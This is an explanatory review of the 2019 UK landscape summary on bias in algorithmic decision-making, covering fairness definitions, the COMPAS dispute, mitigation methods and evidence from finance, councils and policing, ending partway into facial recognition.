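# The 2019 landscape summary on bias in algorithmic decision-making by Michael Rovatsos, Brent Mittelstadt and Ansgar Koene

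## What is the landscape summary, and why was it written?

*Landscape Summary: Bias in Algorithmic Decision-Making* is a 70-page survey of research on how decisions that rely on computers can treat groups of people unfairly. Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute and Ansgar Koene of the University of Nottingham wrote it for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a body that the UK government had set up to advise it on data and artificial intelligence. The CDEI published it on 19 July 2019. The authors explain what algorithmic bias is and how organisations might reduce it, then look at four sectors: financial services, local government, crime and justice, and recruitment.

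Algorithmic bias was a problem before recent technology made it a public issue. In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality found a British medical school guilty of discrimination because the computer program that helped choose applicants for interview was biased against women and against people with non-European names. The CDEI recounts the case in its final report, *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020), which used the landscape summary as one source of evidence. According to the CDEI, organisations had come to hold more data since 1988, and computing had become cheaper. Public bodies were also short of money, and automation offered a way to save it.

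### The commission

Before ministers ordered an inquiry into algorithmic bias, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called for one in *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018). It wanted the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to examine, in particular, how developers could improve their data and avoid relying on unjustified correlations. The government's consultation that year proposed six themes for the centre and, as the centre later explained, marked two of them, targeting and fairness, as urgent. In October, HM Treasury's *Budget 2018* confirmed both topics, assigning the centre to study how data shape people's experiences online and "the potential for bias in decisions made using algorithms".

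In its March work programme, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2019) set aside about a quarter of its resources for the bias review. It planned a literature review alongside technical research and public workshops, and expected to finish by March 2020. The sectors it was likely to choose were ones where algorithms could be used, where decisions had a large effect on people's lives, and where the tools might create or worsen bias, but might also correct existing bias.

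The CDEI commissioned the Open Innovation Team, a Cabinet Office unit that connects officials with researchers, and the unit engaged a group under Rovatsos. Singer-Hobbs, a doctoral student on secondment to the unit, described its work in *How I'm helping to shape your digital future* (2019). It included managing literature reviews, arranging seminars, and helping the CDEI with questions as basic as what the terms meant. Two outside specialists read drafts of the survey: Rune Nyrup of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Michael Veale of the Alan Turing Institute, some of whose research it cites.

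The landscape summary took about half a year to complete. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) released it on the same day as its interim report on bias, together with a companion summary on online targeting. The CDEI said the summaries had informed its interim reports, so officials must have been working from them before publication.

### The authors and UnBias

Rovatsos works on artificial intelligence and multi-agent systems, in which several programs or people interact, and is interested in software that can understand and support human collaboration. Mittelstadt specialises in the ethics of algorithms. The landscape summary cites two papers that Mittelstadt co-wrote: a 2016 map of the ethical debate, which describes algorithms as "inescapably value laden", and a 2017 argument that European data protection law contains no real right to an explanation of automated decisions.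 Luciano Floridi, who co-wrote both, sat on the CDEI's first board, whose members the government announced in *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics* (2018).

Koene came to the subject from robotics and neuroscience, and by 2019 was working on technical standards. In *Algorithmic bias*, Koene had proposed that the IEEE, an engineers' association that issues such standards, write one on bias in algorithms. Koene later chaired the working group, as Horizon Digital Economy Research noted in *IEEE P70003 standard on algorithmic bias is published*. The IEEE (2025) published the standard in January 2025, five and a half years after the landscape summary.

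Rovatsos and Koene had already belonged to the same project, UnBias, which studied how people experience internet services that depend on algorithms. The project ran from September 2016 to December 2018 with funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council. Groups at Nottingham, Oxford and Edinburgh ran studies with users and worked with young people to produce a "fairness toolkit" of educational materials. The UnBias team page lists Rovatsos, and Koene as a co-investigator. It does not list Mittelstadt, as the Oxford partner was a computer science group, not the Oxford Internet Institute.

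Rovatsos and colleagues describe the UnBias toolkit among the ways of reducing bias, and credit the IEEE's standards initiative with "significant efforts" to involve civil society, but they don't mention their own part in the work in either place. The passages are short, and people qualified to survey a field have usually worked in it, but a line of disclosure would have helped.

### The basic concepts

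An algorithm is a set of precise instructions for processing information. In a conventional program, people write each step by hand. In machine learning, developers supply past cases and an objective, and a training procedure finds patterns in the cases that serve the objective. Rovatsos and colleagues describe such systems as writing "their own sequence of steps", which overstates what usually happens. In its final review, the CDEI explains more precisely that training produces a model, which may be as simple as a weighted average of a few data fields or as complicated as a large decision tree. An organisation then applies the model to new people.

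The word "bias" has two meanings. Statisticians call an algorithm biased if its results are wrong on average for the population in question. In ordinary speech, and in most of the landscape summary, bias means unfair treatment of a group. Either can occur without the other. If 30 per cent of offenders in every group reoffend and a score puts everyone's risk at 40 per cent, the score is statistically biased but favours no group. A different score might predict each group's arrests correctly on average and still be unfair, if the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct.

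The landscape summary gives two slightly inconsistent definitions of algorithmic bias. The main text defines it as unfair treatment that can result from *using* an algorithm to support a decision, while the glossary defines it as the "systematic, repeatable behaviour of an algorithm" that leads to such treatment. If an official harmed a group by trusting a sound score too much, that would count as algorithmic bias under the first definition but probably not under the second. The first definition fits the rest of the summary better.

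Britain's Equality Act 2010 defines the groups that matter most here. It forbids discrimination based on nine protected characteristics: race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and marriage and civil partnership. The summary's glossary omits sexual orientation, but its main text lists all nine. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify it as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim.

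Indirect discrimination is the more common worry with algorithms, because of proxies. A proxy is a permitted piece of data that correlates with a protected characteristic and can stand in for it. A developer may delete ethnicity from the data, but if ethnicity correlates strongly with postcode, the model can still use postcode to produce racially skewed results. It is odd, then, that the glossary has an entry for direct discrimination but not for indirect discrimination. The direct discrimination entry is also too narrow as a guide to the law. It requires someone to use group membership "consciously and explicitly", but a tribunal can find direct discrimination where the prejudice was unconscious.

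### Five points at which bias can enter

Rovatsos and colleagues identify five points where bias can enter an algorithmic decision: the training data, the design, the output, the human use of the output, and retraining. They adapt the scheme from earlier papers by Danks and London and by Silva and Kenney. Their only worked example, about a probation officer, covers just the human use of a risk score. Probation is a natural choice because the government named it among the decisions at stake when it announced the review in *Investigation launched into potential for bias in algorithmic decision-making in society* (2019). The same score can illustrate the other four points, with some invented figures.

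If 40 per cent of people in both group A and group B commit another offence within two years, but the police catch half of the reoffenders in A and three quarters of those in B, the records will show reoffending rates of 20 per cent and 30 per cent. A model trained on these records will rate B as 50 per cent riskier than A, although the two groups reoffend at the same rate. The CDEI makes the same point in its final review, warning that a tool of this sort risks predicting who gets caught. Nobody can find the error by inspecting the records alone, because they omit the offences that police missed.

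The next source of bias is design. Rovatsos and colleagues give the example of programmers who weight variables incorrectly, intentionally or not. This describes a hand-built scorecard well, but in machine learning the training procedure sets the weights. Developers instead influence the model by choosing what it predicts and which data it uses. If they choose "arrested again" as the outcome, the predictions will also reflect police practice. If they include postcodes, the model may be able to tell A from B even without a field for ethnicity.

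The landscape summary discusses the output and its use together, and says little about the form an output takes. Yet a probation service rarely wants a bare percentage. If it labels everyone above 25 per cent "high risk", a ten-point gap that came from policing becomes a difference in category, because the average member of B, at 30 per cent, is labelled high risk and the average member of A, at 20 per cent, is not.

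In one example in the landscape summary, an officer does not properly understand the system that rates offenders and comes to think of it as objective and infallible. She accepts its ratings without considering what her own knowledge of the offender might suggest. This is automation bias, the tendency of people to defer to a machine's advice. The summary covers tools that only advise, as well as systems that decide alone, because a tool meant to assist a decision can end up making it. The mechanism is plausible, but the summary cites no study at this point of how often officials defer or what makes them stop.

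Retraining a model on new records can widen the gap between groups, an effect engineers call a feedback loop. Officers supervise high-risk offenders more closely, so they detect more of their offences. If the share of reoffenders caught in group B rises from 75 to 90 per cent, B's recorded reoffending rate rises from 30 to 36 per cent, even though its members behave exactly as before. The next version of the model learns from these records, in which the gap between the groups has grown from 10 points to 16. Rovatsos and colleagues add that the new data often consist of operators' own judgements about whether earlier predictions were accurate or useful, which makes matters worse if the operators have stopped questioning the predictions. They are right to say only that bias *can* grow in this way, because closer supervision might also help people stay out of trouble, in which case B's recorded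 rate could fall.

### Scope and method

Rovatsos, Mittelstadt and Koene largely limit themselves to unintended bias that affects protected characteristics. They leave out deliberate discrimination by employers, as well as positive discrimination, such as state support aimed at ethnic minorities. They accept that bias outside their scope may still break consumer or data protection law, and that plenty of unethical conduct is legal. The boundary is practical, and they do not always keep to it. Their definition of algorithmic bias gives "type of worker" as an example of a group that might suffer, but the Equality Act does not protect types of worker as such.

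Citing Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Jędrzej Niklas, they also acknowledge that attention to algorithms can obscure discrimination that arises from wider social systems, and they return to the point when they discuss remedies. On this view, bias in software is one part of a larger pattern of injustice, and someone who treats it as a special problem will tend to look for a technical fix. In the probation example, a developer could adjust the score until A and B came out equal, but the police would still catch reoffenders in B more often. They accept this objection but keep to the survey's plan, which their commission had fixed.

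The landscape summary is a narrative survey. Rovatsos and colleagues draw on journal articles, conference papers, parliamentary reports, popular books and journalism, but do not explain how they chose these sources. In a systematic review, they would have published their databases, search terms and rules for including studies so that others could repeat the search. At least one reference is clearly a mistake. To support a technique for altering training data, they cite a study of individual investors on the Ho Chi Minh City stock exchange.

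A narrative survey was a reasonable choice for a briefing to policymakers on a tight timetable, but it weakens one of the main conclusions, that there is "frustratingly little empirical evidence" of algorithmic bias at work. Rovatsos, Mittelstadt and Koene note that relevant research appears under many headings, including algorithmic fairness, big data, data transparency and AI ethics. The results of a search therefore depend heavily on its terms, and without knowing them a reader cannot tell how much of the gap reflects a lack of research and how much reflects the search. The summary attributes the gap to companies guarding their systems and data from researchers, which makes a real gap likely.

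Rovatsos gave a shorter account of the results on the Open Innovation Team's blog that August. In *Algorithms*, Rovatsos (2019) reports three findings. First, people interpret fairness in many ways, often incompatible ones, and machines cannot settle disagreements about it that society has not settled. Second, the consequences of bias vary with the setting. A prison sentence is worse than a refused credit increase, but marking women's CVs down slightly may affect millions of applicants. Third, the law covers some forms of algorithmic bias and misses others, and data protection law may even hinder attempts to reduce it.

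The blog post is blunter than the survey on that last subject. Rovatsos writes that even where the law is sufficient, it can establish only what is "legal", "not necessarily what should be considered 'fair'". The difference shows in one of the post's examples, in which an algorithm may associate low income with higher crime rates and so produce worse outcomes for ethnic groups that earn less. A court could ask whether this is unjustified indirect discrimination against those groups. But income is not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act, so a defendant from the ethnic majority with the same low income and the same raised score would have no such claim.

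## How does it say bias can be measured and reduced?

People have to decide what fairness is before they can measure unfairness. Rovatsos and colleagues begin with two broad definitions. Procedural fairness is about how an organisation reaches a decision, including whether it treats everyone's data the same way, consults other people when setting the rules, and allows appeals. Outcome fairness is about how the results fall across individuals and groups. An employer can achieve one without the other. For example, if it judges all applicants by the same criteria, but one of these is a type of education that few members of some groups have had, the procedure is equal but the shortlist will underrepresent those groups.

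The right standard of fairness may depend on the setting. Rovatsos and colleagues cite Reuben Binns, who asks whether different parts of social life need their own. For example, most people accept that an employer may test job applicants' ability, but not that a state may test the ability of voters.

### Three statistical definitions

To test an algorithm, an analyst needs something to calculate. Rovatsos and colleagues list three formal definitions in common use:

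- **Anti-classification:** the model does not use protected characteristics, or proxies that reveal them.
- **Classification or outcome error parity:** protected groups receive equal proportions of positive outcomes, or equal proportions of errors.
- **Calibration:** people with the same risk score turn out to have the same rate of the outcome, whichever group they belong to.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, discuss nearly the same list and argue that every item on it can harm the people it is meant to protect. Like Rovatsos and colleagues, they point out that anti-classification can harm women in the criminal courts. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex overstates their risk. Data on COMPAS, a reoffending score used by courts in Broward County, Florida, fit this pattern. According to ProPublica's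 *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 61 per cent of the men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, against 48 per cent of the women. The maker offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

Calibration is a weak guarantee of fairness. A bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring their income and credit history, and the scores would be calibrated as long as minority and majority applicants in each neighbourhood defaulted at the same rate. But the bank would be turning away creditworthy people from minorities because of where they lived.

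Another problem is that the parity definition joins two different tests with an "or". Suppose half of one group and a quarter of another reoffend, and a tool predicts every case correctly. It passes the test of equal errors because it makes none, but it fails the test of equal outcomes because it flags 50 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of the other. Corbett-Davies and Goel also put both tests under one heading, but they make clear that the heading covers a family of statistics. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, treats the two tests separately. An employer or university may want, or may be legally required, to select equal proportions of each group, but Chouldechova finds that goal hard to justify in predicting reoffending.

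### Why the definitions conflict

Rovatsos and colleagues state that error parity is incompatible with calibration, but they do not show why. The reason is arithmetic. For a tool that sorts people into high and low risk, Chouldechova gives this identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it misses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The derivation starts with the reoffenders whom the tool catches, who make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them, the tool wrongly flags (1 − PPV) / PPV other people. Dividing these false alarms by the share of the group who do not reoffend, 1 − p, gives the FPR.

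In an invented example, groups C and D have different base rates, but a tool has the same positive predictive value (60 per cent) and false negative rate (40 per cent) for both.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Base rate | 50% | 25% |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 250 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 200 | 100 |
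| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 750 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 13.3% |

The tool's flags are equally reliable in both groups, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But someone in C who will not reoffend is three times as likely to be wrongly flagged as someone in D who will not. A developer could lower C's false positive rate to 13.3 per cent and keep the PPV at 60 per cent, but the tool would then miss 80 per cent of C's reoffenders, twice the share it misses in D.

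The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the tool predicts perfectly. If the tool simply flags people as likely reoffenders, the conflict also disappears when every flagged person reoffends, even if the tool misses some reoffenders. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a related theorem about scores that express a probability. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both. A score can meet all three only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and it can come close to meeting them only if it is close to one of those cases. The theorem applies to human judgement as much as to software. Rovatsos and colleagues cite this paper for a definition of discrimination but leave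 out its theorem.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that a tool can equalise one type of error across groups while staying calibrated, but the result is no better than taking an existing tool and randomising some of its predictions.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, software developed by Northpointe (now Equivant), made this conflict famous. It turns questionnaire answers into scores from 1 to 10. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained the scores of people awaiting trial in Broward County and checked whether police arrested them again within two years. It treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending.

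| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from COMPAS's error rates that the tool was biased against black defendants. The company, Equivant, replied in its *Response to ProPublica* that these statistics ignored the groups' different base rates, and that its scores were equally predictive for both. Chouldechova analysed the same data and confirmed both sides' numbers. COMPAS was roughly calibrated, and its high ratings were about equally reliable for black and white defendants, but its error rates differed greatly between the two groups.

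ProPublica found a PPV of 61 per cent and an FNR of 37 per cent for all defendants together. If COMPAS had had those same rates for each race, then by the identity its false positive rates would still have been 42 per cent for black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants, because the base rates differed.

Rovatsos and colleagues report both sides of the COMPAS dispute but explain it wrongly. They attribute it to a choice between catching as many high-risk people as possible and wrongly flagging as few as possible, which is a choice of threshold. A lower cutoff catches more reoffenders and wrongly flags more people, but this happens among both black and white defendants and does not explain the gap between them. When ProPublica tried a stricter cutoff, counting only scores of 8 and above, the false positive rates fell to 16 per cent for black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants,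 but the ratio between them grew from two to three. Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of cutoffs. The threshold explanation fits COMPAS much less well than it fits HART, a Durham police tool whose developers deliberately accepted more false positives in order to miss fewer dangerous offenders.

They come closer when they mention that reoffending rates differ by race, but they say only that this makes it "mathematically likely" that predictive values will be similar while false negative rates are not. Different base rates do not make predictive values similar, but if a tool's predictive values are equal, different base rates guarantee unequal error rates, apart from the exceptions above. They then mistakenly describe a moral trade-off between "optimising true positives" and "reducing false negatives", which are the same aim. Group C has 500 reoffenders, so each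 extra one the tool catches is one fewer it misses. They probably meant "false positives".

The moral choice is which inequality to accept. Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates can lead to unequal sentences under a simple rule. If judges gave everyone above the cutoff an extra year, black defendants who would not reoffend would, at ProPublica's error rates, serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that an accurate score will produce different error rates whenever risk is distributed differently in the two groups. To equalize them, a court may have to treat some low-risk people as high risk, or the reverse. They generally prefer to estimate risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. A judge has good reason to want a score of 7 to mean the same thing for every defendant, but a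 defendant who would not have reoffended has equally good reason to ask why people like her are so much more likely to get a 7 if they are black.

Neither side's statistics can show whether the base rates are right, because they count arrests, not offences. Rovatsos and colleagues write that reoffending rates "do in fact differ", but arrest data can't establish that. As in the probation example, uneven policing may have skewed the records. Corbett-Davies and Goel think this is a particular danger with minor drug offences, and note that some developers predict arrests for violent crime instead, because researchers believe those records are less distorted.

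ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the two-year reoffending rate at 36.2 per cent, not 45.1 per cent. The correction changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Methods of reducing bias

Developers can intervene at three stages. In pre-processing, they change the data before training, for example by removing a field, altering some records or giving some records more weight. In-processing changes the model itself. The landscape summary gives the example of training a separate model for each protected group, though Rovatsos and colleagues point out that a person can belong to more than one group, as an Asian woman does. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes another approach, in which a second model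 is trained to predict people's protected characteristics from the first model's outputs. Developers then train the first model to make those characteristics harder to predict.

Post-processing adjusts a finished model's results. Rovatsos and colleagues imagine a probation tool that consistently ranks one ethnic group as higher risk than others, and an officer who lowers that group's risk ratings. The example is risky to offer without comment. A higher average rating is not necessarily an error, and the officer would be treating two people with the same rating differently because of their ethnicity, which looks a lot like direct discrimination under the Equality Act.

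According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), pre-processing works with almost any model, in-processing usually achieves the best balance between accuracy and fairness, and post-processing does not require retraining the model. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found in-processing in 45 per cent of them and pre-processing in 38 per cent. Post-processing was the least common.

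By 2019 companies had begun to package these methods as software. IBM's free toolkit offered more than 70 measures of fairness and ten algorithms for reducing bias. The toolkit makes testing easier, but its users still have to choose which measure matters.

Rovatsos and colleagues give as much attention to methods that do not alter the model at all:

- **Impact assessments.** The AI Now Institute, an American research group, proposed that public agencies assess a system's effects on fairness before buying it, publish the assessment and invite comments. Canada's government adopted a version. In Britain, data protection law requires an impact assessment for most machine learning that uses personal data, but public bodies need not publish it.
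- **Documentation.** Researchers at Microsoft and Google worked on "datasheets" that record where a dataset came from and what it is suitable for. A Google team proposed "model cards", which report how well a model performs for different groups.
- **Audits.** Outsiders can test a system by sending it real or simulated users and comparing the results by group. An audit of this kind can reveal that one group sees higher prices, but not why.
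- **Standards.** In 2016 the British Standards Institute published a guide to the ethical design of robots that lists 20 hazards. Several bodies, including the IEEE, were working on standards that covered algorithmic bias.

Rovatsos, Mittelstadt and Koene warn that self-assessment can turn into a checklist unless there is a clear way for its findings to change the system, and they want outside researchers, regulators and affected people to take part where possible. This advice is sound and applies equally to the statistical methods, because a model that passes its tests before launch may develop new biases when it is used on new data.

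### Do the methods work?

Rovatsos and colleagues found "little research" into how well these techniques worked in real settings, and described the software tools as relatively untested. Later experiments give mixed results. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tests a method that sets a different threshold for each group, which helped in some of the eight evaluations and did harm in others. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* concludes that the value of reweighting training data depends on which measure of fairness the developer wants to improve. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites a study of image-recognition tasks in which bias-reduction methods narrowed the gaps between groups by making the results worse for everyone, and another study in which they harmed the best-off group without helping the worst-off.

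In the most instructive test, Amsterdam built a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. An employee then checked each one, according to the city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register. Journalists analysed the results in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Which group the original model seemed biased against depended on how bias was defined. Among applicants who did not warrant investigation, it flagged 44 per cent of those without Dutch nationality and 26 per cent of Dutch people, which looks like bias against foreigners. But 40 per cent of the Dutch people it flagged did not warrant investigation, compared with 33 per cent of the others, which looks like bias against the Dutch.

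The city chose to have the model wrongly flag the same share of each group's applicants. Its developers reweighted the training data, giving more weight to Western applicants who had warranted investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. Before reweighting, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western nationals as Western nationals. Afterwards that gap nearly vanished, but the gap between parents and non-parents grew.

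Between June and August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, and the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that warranted investigation. The city shelved it that November. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, which would explain the extra flags but not the reversal. One three-month pilot of one model does not prove that reweighting fails in general, but it does show that a careful developer can remove a bias in testing and still find a new one in use.

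Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, raises a more basic objection in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts found that statistical methods can measure how many more men than women an algorithm selects, but not whether there is a good reason for the difference. Under British law, too, indirect discrimination depends on justification. Weerts also criticises developers who simply tell an algorithm to select equal numbers of men and women, because there are countless ways to do that and many have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equality.

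The bias standard from Koene's IEEE working group, numbered P7003 in draft and now called IEEE 7003-2024, took seven years to develop (Horizon Digital Economy Research). It centres on a "Bias Profile", which developers use throughout a system's life cycle to separate harmful bias from the distinctions the system needs to make. The standard includes criteria for choosing the data used to check a system for bias, guidance on stating the uses for which a developer has validated it, and advice on preventing users from misreading its output (IEEE, 2024). These are sensible answers to problems that Rovatsos and colleagues describe. But the standard governs process, so an organisation can follow it and still produce a biased system. Evidence that it reduces bias would have to come from systems in use.

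### The data needed for testing

Calculating error rates by ethnicity requires knowing people's ethnicity, so an organisation that removes this field to satisfy anti-classification can no longer test its system against the other definitions of fairness. Rovatsos and colleagues therefore see a conflict between testing for bias and privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018 restrict the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health, and at first sight an organisation would need each person's explicit consent to use them in a test for bias. Consent may be hard to get later if the organisation did not ask for it at the outset.

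But the Act contains an exemption, which Rovatsos and colleagues cite. An organisation may process sensitive data where this is necessary to check or monitor whether groups have equality of opportunity or treatment, in order to promote or maintain that equality. Ministers can add further exemptions by regulation. The legal obstacle is therefore smaller than the landscape summary's executive summary and mitigation chapter suggest, because they mention the restrictions but not the exemption. The CDEI took a similarly permissive view of the law in its final review.

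The exemption fits monitoring better than it fits some of the remedies. A bank that calculates its error rates by ethnicity once a year is clearly keeping equality under review. But if it also uses applicants' ethnicity to choose which model assesses them, it is using the data to make individual decisions, which the wording quoted by Rovatsos and colleagues does not obviously cover. They do not discuss this difference, although they note that many in-processing methods need data on protected characteristics.

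The organisation that holds the data may also be unable to share them with outside auditors. Data protection law prevented the city of Amsterdam from giving individual records to journalists at Lighthouse Reports, so the city ran their tests itself and returned totals for each group. The journalists could then compare error rates, but they had to trust the city's figures.

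## What did it find in the four sectors, and how has that evidence held up?

Organisations in all four sectors were using more algorithms, but hardly anyone had measured whether the systems in use treated some groups unfairly. Rovatsos and colleagues found few systematic studies of bias in lending or recruitment, and none in local government. In predictive policing, researchers had only simulated how bias might build up over time. Much of the evidence came from the United States.

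Britain did have one well-documented system, the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which prisons and probation officers in England and Wales used to score people's risk of reoffending. In the 2000s officials realised that it predicted less well for women than for men, and began to model the effect of age separately for each sex. The Ministry of Justice also published the model's weights, its performance for different groups, and research into disparities by age, gender and ethnicity. Rovatsos and colleagues saw little sign that outside scholars had assessed the weights, so secrecy cannot fully explain the shortage of British studies.

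### Financial services

Lenders have used algorithms since the 1960s. The landscape summary's case study is algorithmic redlining, named after American mortgage lenders' practice of drawing lines on maps around areas where they thought lending to African Americans was too risky. A lender today could do much the same without meaning to discriminate. If its staff used to refuse applicants from certain postcodes, a model trained on their decisions may learn to refuse them too.

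Lenders' records are also incomplete, because a bank learns whether its borrowers repay but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. Rovatsos and colleagues cite research showing that models trained only on successful applicants are less accurate for the kind of people lenders reject. If lenders have mostly refused a particular group, they will have little repayment data on that group to train their models with.

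Some lenders also judge people by the behaviour of others. In 2008 American Express cut one man's credit limit from $10,800 to $3,800 because other customers at shops he had recently used had poor repayment records.

The most striking example in the chapter on finance comes from online retail. In 2016 journalists found that Amazon's free same-day delivery excluded predominantly black neighbourhoods in several American cities, including some that bordered white neighbourhoods with the service. Amazon said it had chosen areas that were close to its warehouses and had many subscribers to Prime, its membership scheme. But membership largely followed the cities' racial divisions, so it acted as a proxy for race. After a backlash, Amazon extended the service across those cities. The case illustrates proxies well, but it is not evidence that banks discriminate. For more detail, the chapter refers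 readers to "Box XX", a placeholder that the editors never filled and that also appears for COMPAS.

Even a gap in lending may not be caused by an algorithm. Rovatsos and colleagues cite a study of American mortgages in which black and Hispanic borrowers were more likely to have expensive loans than white borrowers with similar credit scores. They report that the study's researchers attributed the difference to black and Hispanic borrowers tending to shop around less.

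A closer example of bias in lending came in July 2025, when the attorney general of Massachusetts settled with Earnest, a student loan company, for $2.5 million. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, and that this disadvantaged black and Hispanic applicants. This resembles the American Express case, with colleges in place of shops. Because the company settled, no court ruled on the allegation.

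### Local government

In 2019 nobody knew how many councils used predictive algorithms. In one survey, fewer than 5 per cent of English councils, about 17, said they had AI projects under way. The Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University used freedom of information requests and found at least 53 councils using algorithms to make predictions. There may be more, since some councils gave vague answers or none. Both figures could be right, because a council may not think of a simple statistical model as AI.

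Bristol City Council built a model to predict which young people were at risk of sexual exploitation. It drew on 35 datasets on social problems and some data from the credit agency Experian, and gave every young person in the database a score from 0 to 100. Caseworkers used the scores in deciding whom to help first. The model counted only factors that raise the risk, such as domestic abuse. Caseworkers had to consider for themselves anything that lowers it, such as involvement in social groups.

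This makes a child's score depend partly on how much officials know about the family. If two children live in the same circumstances but only one family claims benefits, that family will probably appear in more official records. The extra records can add risk factors but not protective ones, so that family's child is likely to score higher. Rovatsos and colleagues warn more generally that officials may investigate benefit claimants more often simply because they hold more data on them.

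Bristol's developers avoided the label "high risk" and traffic-light colours to discourage caseworkers from deferring to the score. They also checked the model's accuracy every week, although a single accuracy figure can hide poor results for a small group. They could not correct some errors at the source, such as the wrong names and dates of birth that often appeared in arrest records. Rovatsos and colleagues give no error rates for different groups in Bristol, so the case shows how bias could arise there but not whether it did.

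Hackney, in east London, worked with the companies Xantura and EY on a system to identify families who might need support, but dropped it in 2019. According to a document from EY and London Councils, more than 80 per cent of the households that the model rated most at risk really were at risk. Rovatsos and colleagues say that outsiders would also need to know how many people it had wrongly identified as high risk, but the 80 per cent figure already implies that this was fewer than one in five of those flagged. The figure doesn't show how many at-risk families the system missed, or whether its mistakes fell more heavily on some groups.

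The best evidence on council algorithms now comes from Amsterdam's welfare model, whose error rates journalists published in 2025. The model became biased again once the city put it to use, which supports the general concern about councils but doesn't show whether Bristol or Hackney treated anyone unfairly.

### Predictive policing

Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) rated people's risk of reoffending within two years as low, moderate or high. It used 34 kinds of data, including age, gender and offending history. The rating helped officers decide who could join Checkpoint, a programme offering an alternative to prosecution.

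The developers tuned HART to err on the side of caution, because Durham thought it worse to let a dangerous person onto the programme than to keep a safe one off it. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 out of 1,000 people will commit a serious offence. At one setting, the tool flags 60 of them and 100 harmless people. At a more cautious setting, it flags 90 of them and 300 harmless people. The more cautious setting catches 30 more dangerous offenders, but it also keeps 200 more harmless people off the programme.

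Rovatsos and colleagues expect many people would agree with Durham's choice. They object that probably only a few people made a decision that could affect many. They also report that an early version of HART included categories for racial heritage, and that some versions used Experian's Mosaic, a marketing tool that draws on postcodes. They cite no error rates by ethnicity, so the effect of these choices is unknown. Durham has since retired HART.

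Other police tools forecast where crime will happen, which can create a feedback loop. Suppose two districts each have 20 offences a week, but by chance police records show 55 past offences in the first and 50 in the second. The software sends every spare patrol to the first district, where officers discover 10 offences a week. They discover none in the second because they aren't there. After ten weeks the records show 155 offences in the first district and still 50 in the second, so the forecast seems correct even though both districts have the same amount of crime.

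In reality victims would report crimes in both districts, which would slow the divergence. The strength of the loop therefore depends on how much of a force's data comes from its own patrols. Rovatsos and colleagues cite a simulation that produced "runaway feedback loops", but acknowledge that nobody had measured the long-term effects in a real city. They also cite research on Baltimore, Chicago and New Orleans, where police records came partly from periods of unlawful and racially biased policing. That research gives good reason to distrust the data, but it does not show that software made the bias worse.

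Kent Police dropped PredPol, the best-known crime-mapping software, in 2018 after five years. In its final review, the CDEI found that British police were using very few data analytics tools of any kind. But Amnesty International UK reported in 2025 that most British forces had used crime-mapping tools.

### Facial recognition

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers to likely matches. By 2019 three British police forces had tried it: Leicestershire, South Wales and London's Metropolitan Police (the Met). Rovatsos and colleagues write that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had found "high rates of misidentification", averaging around 95 per cent.

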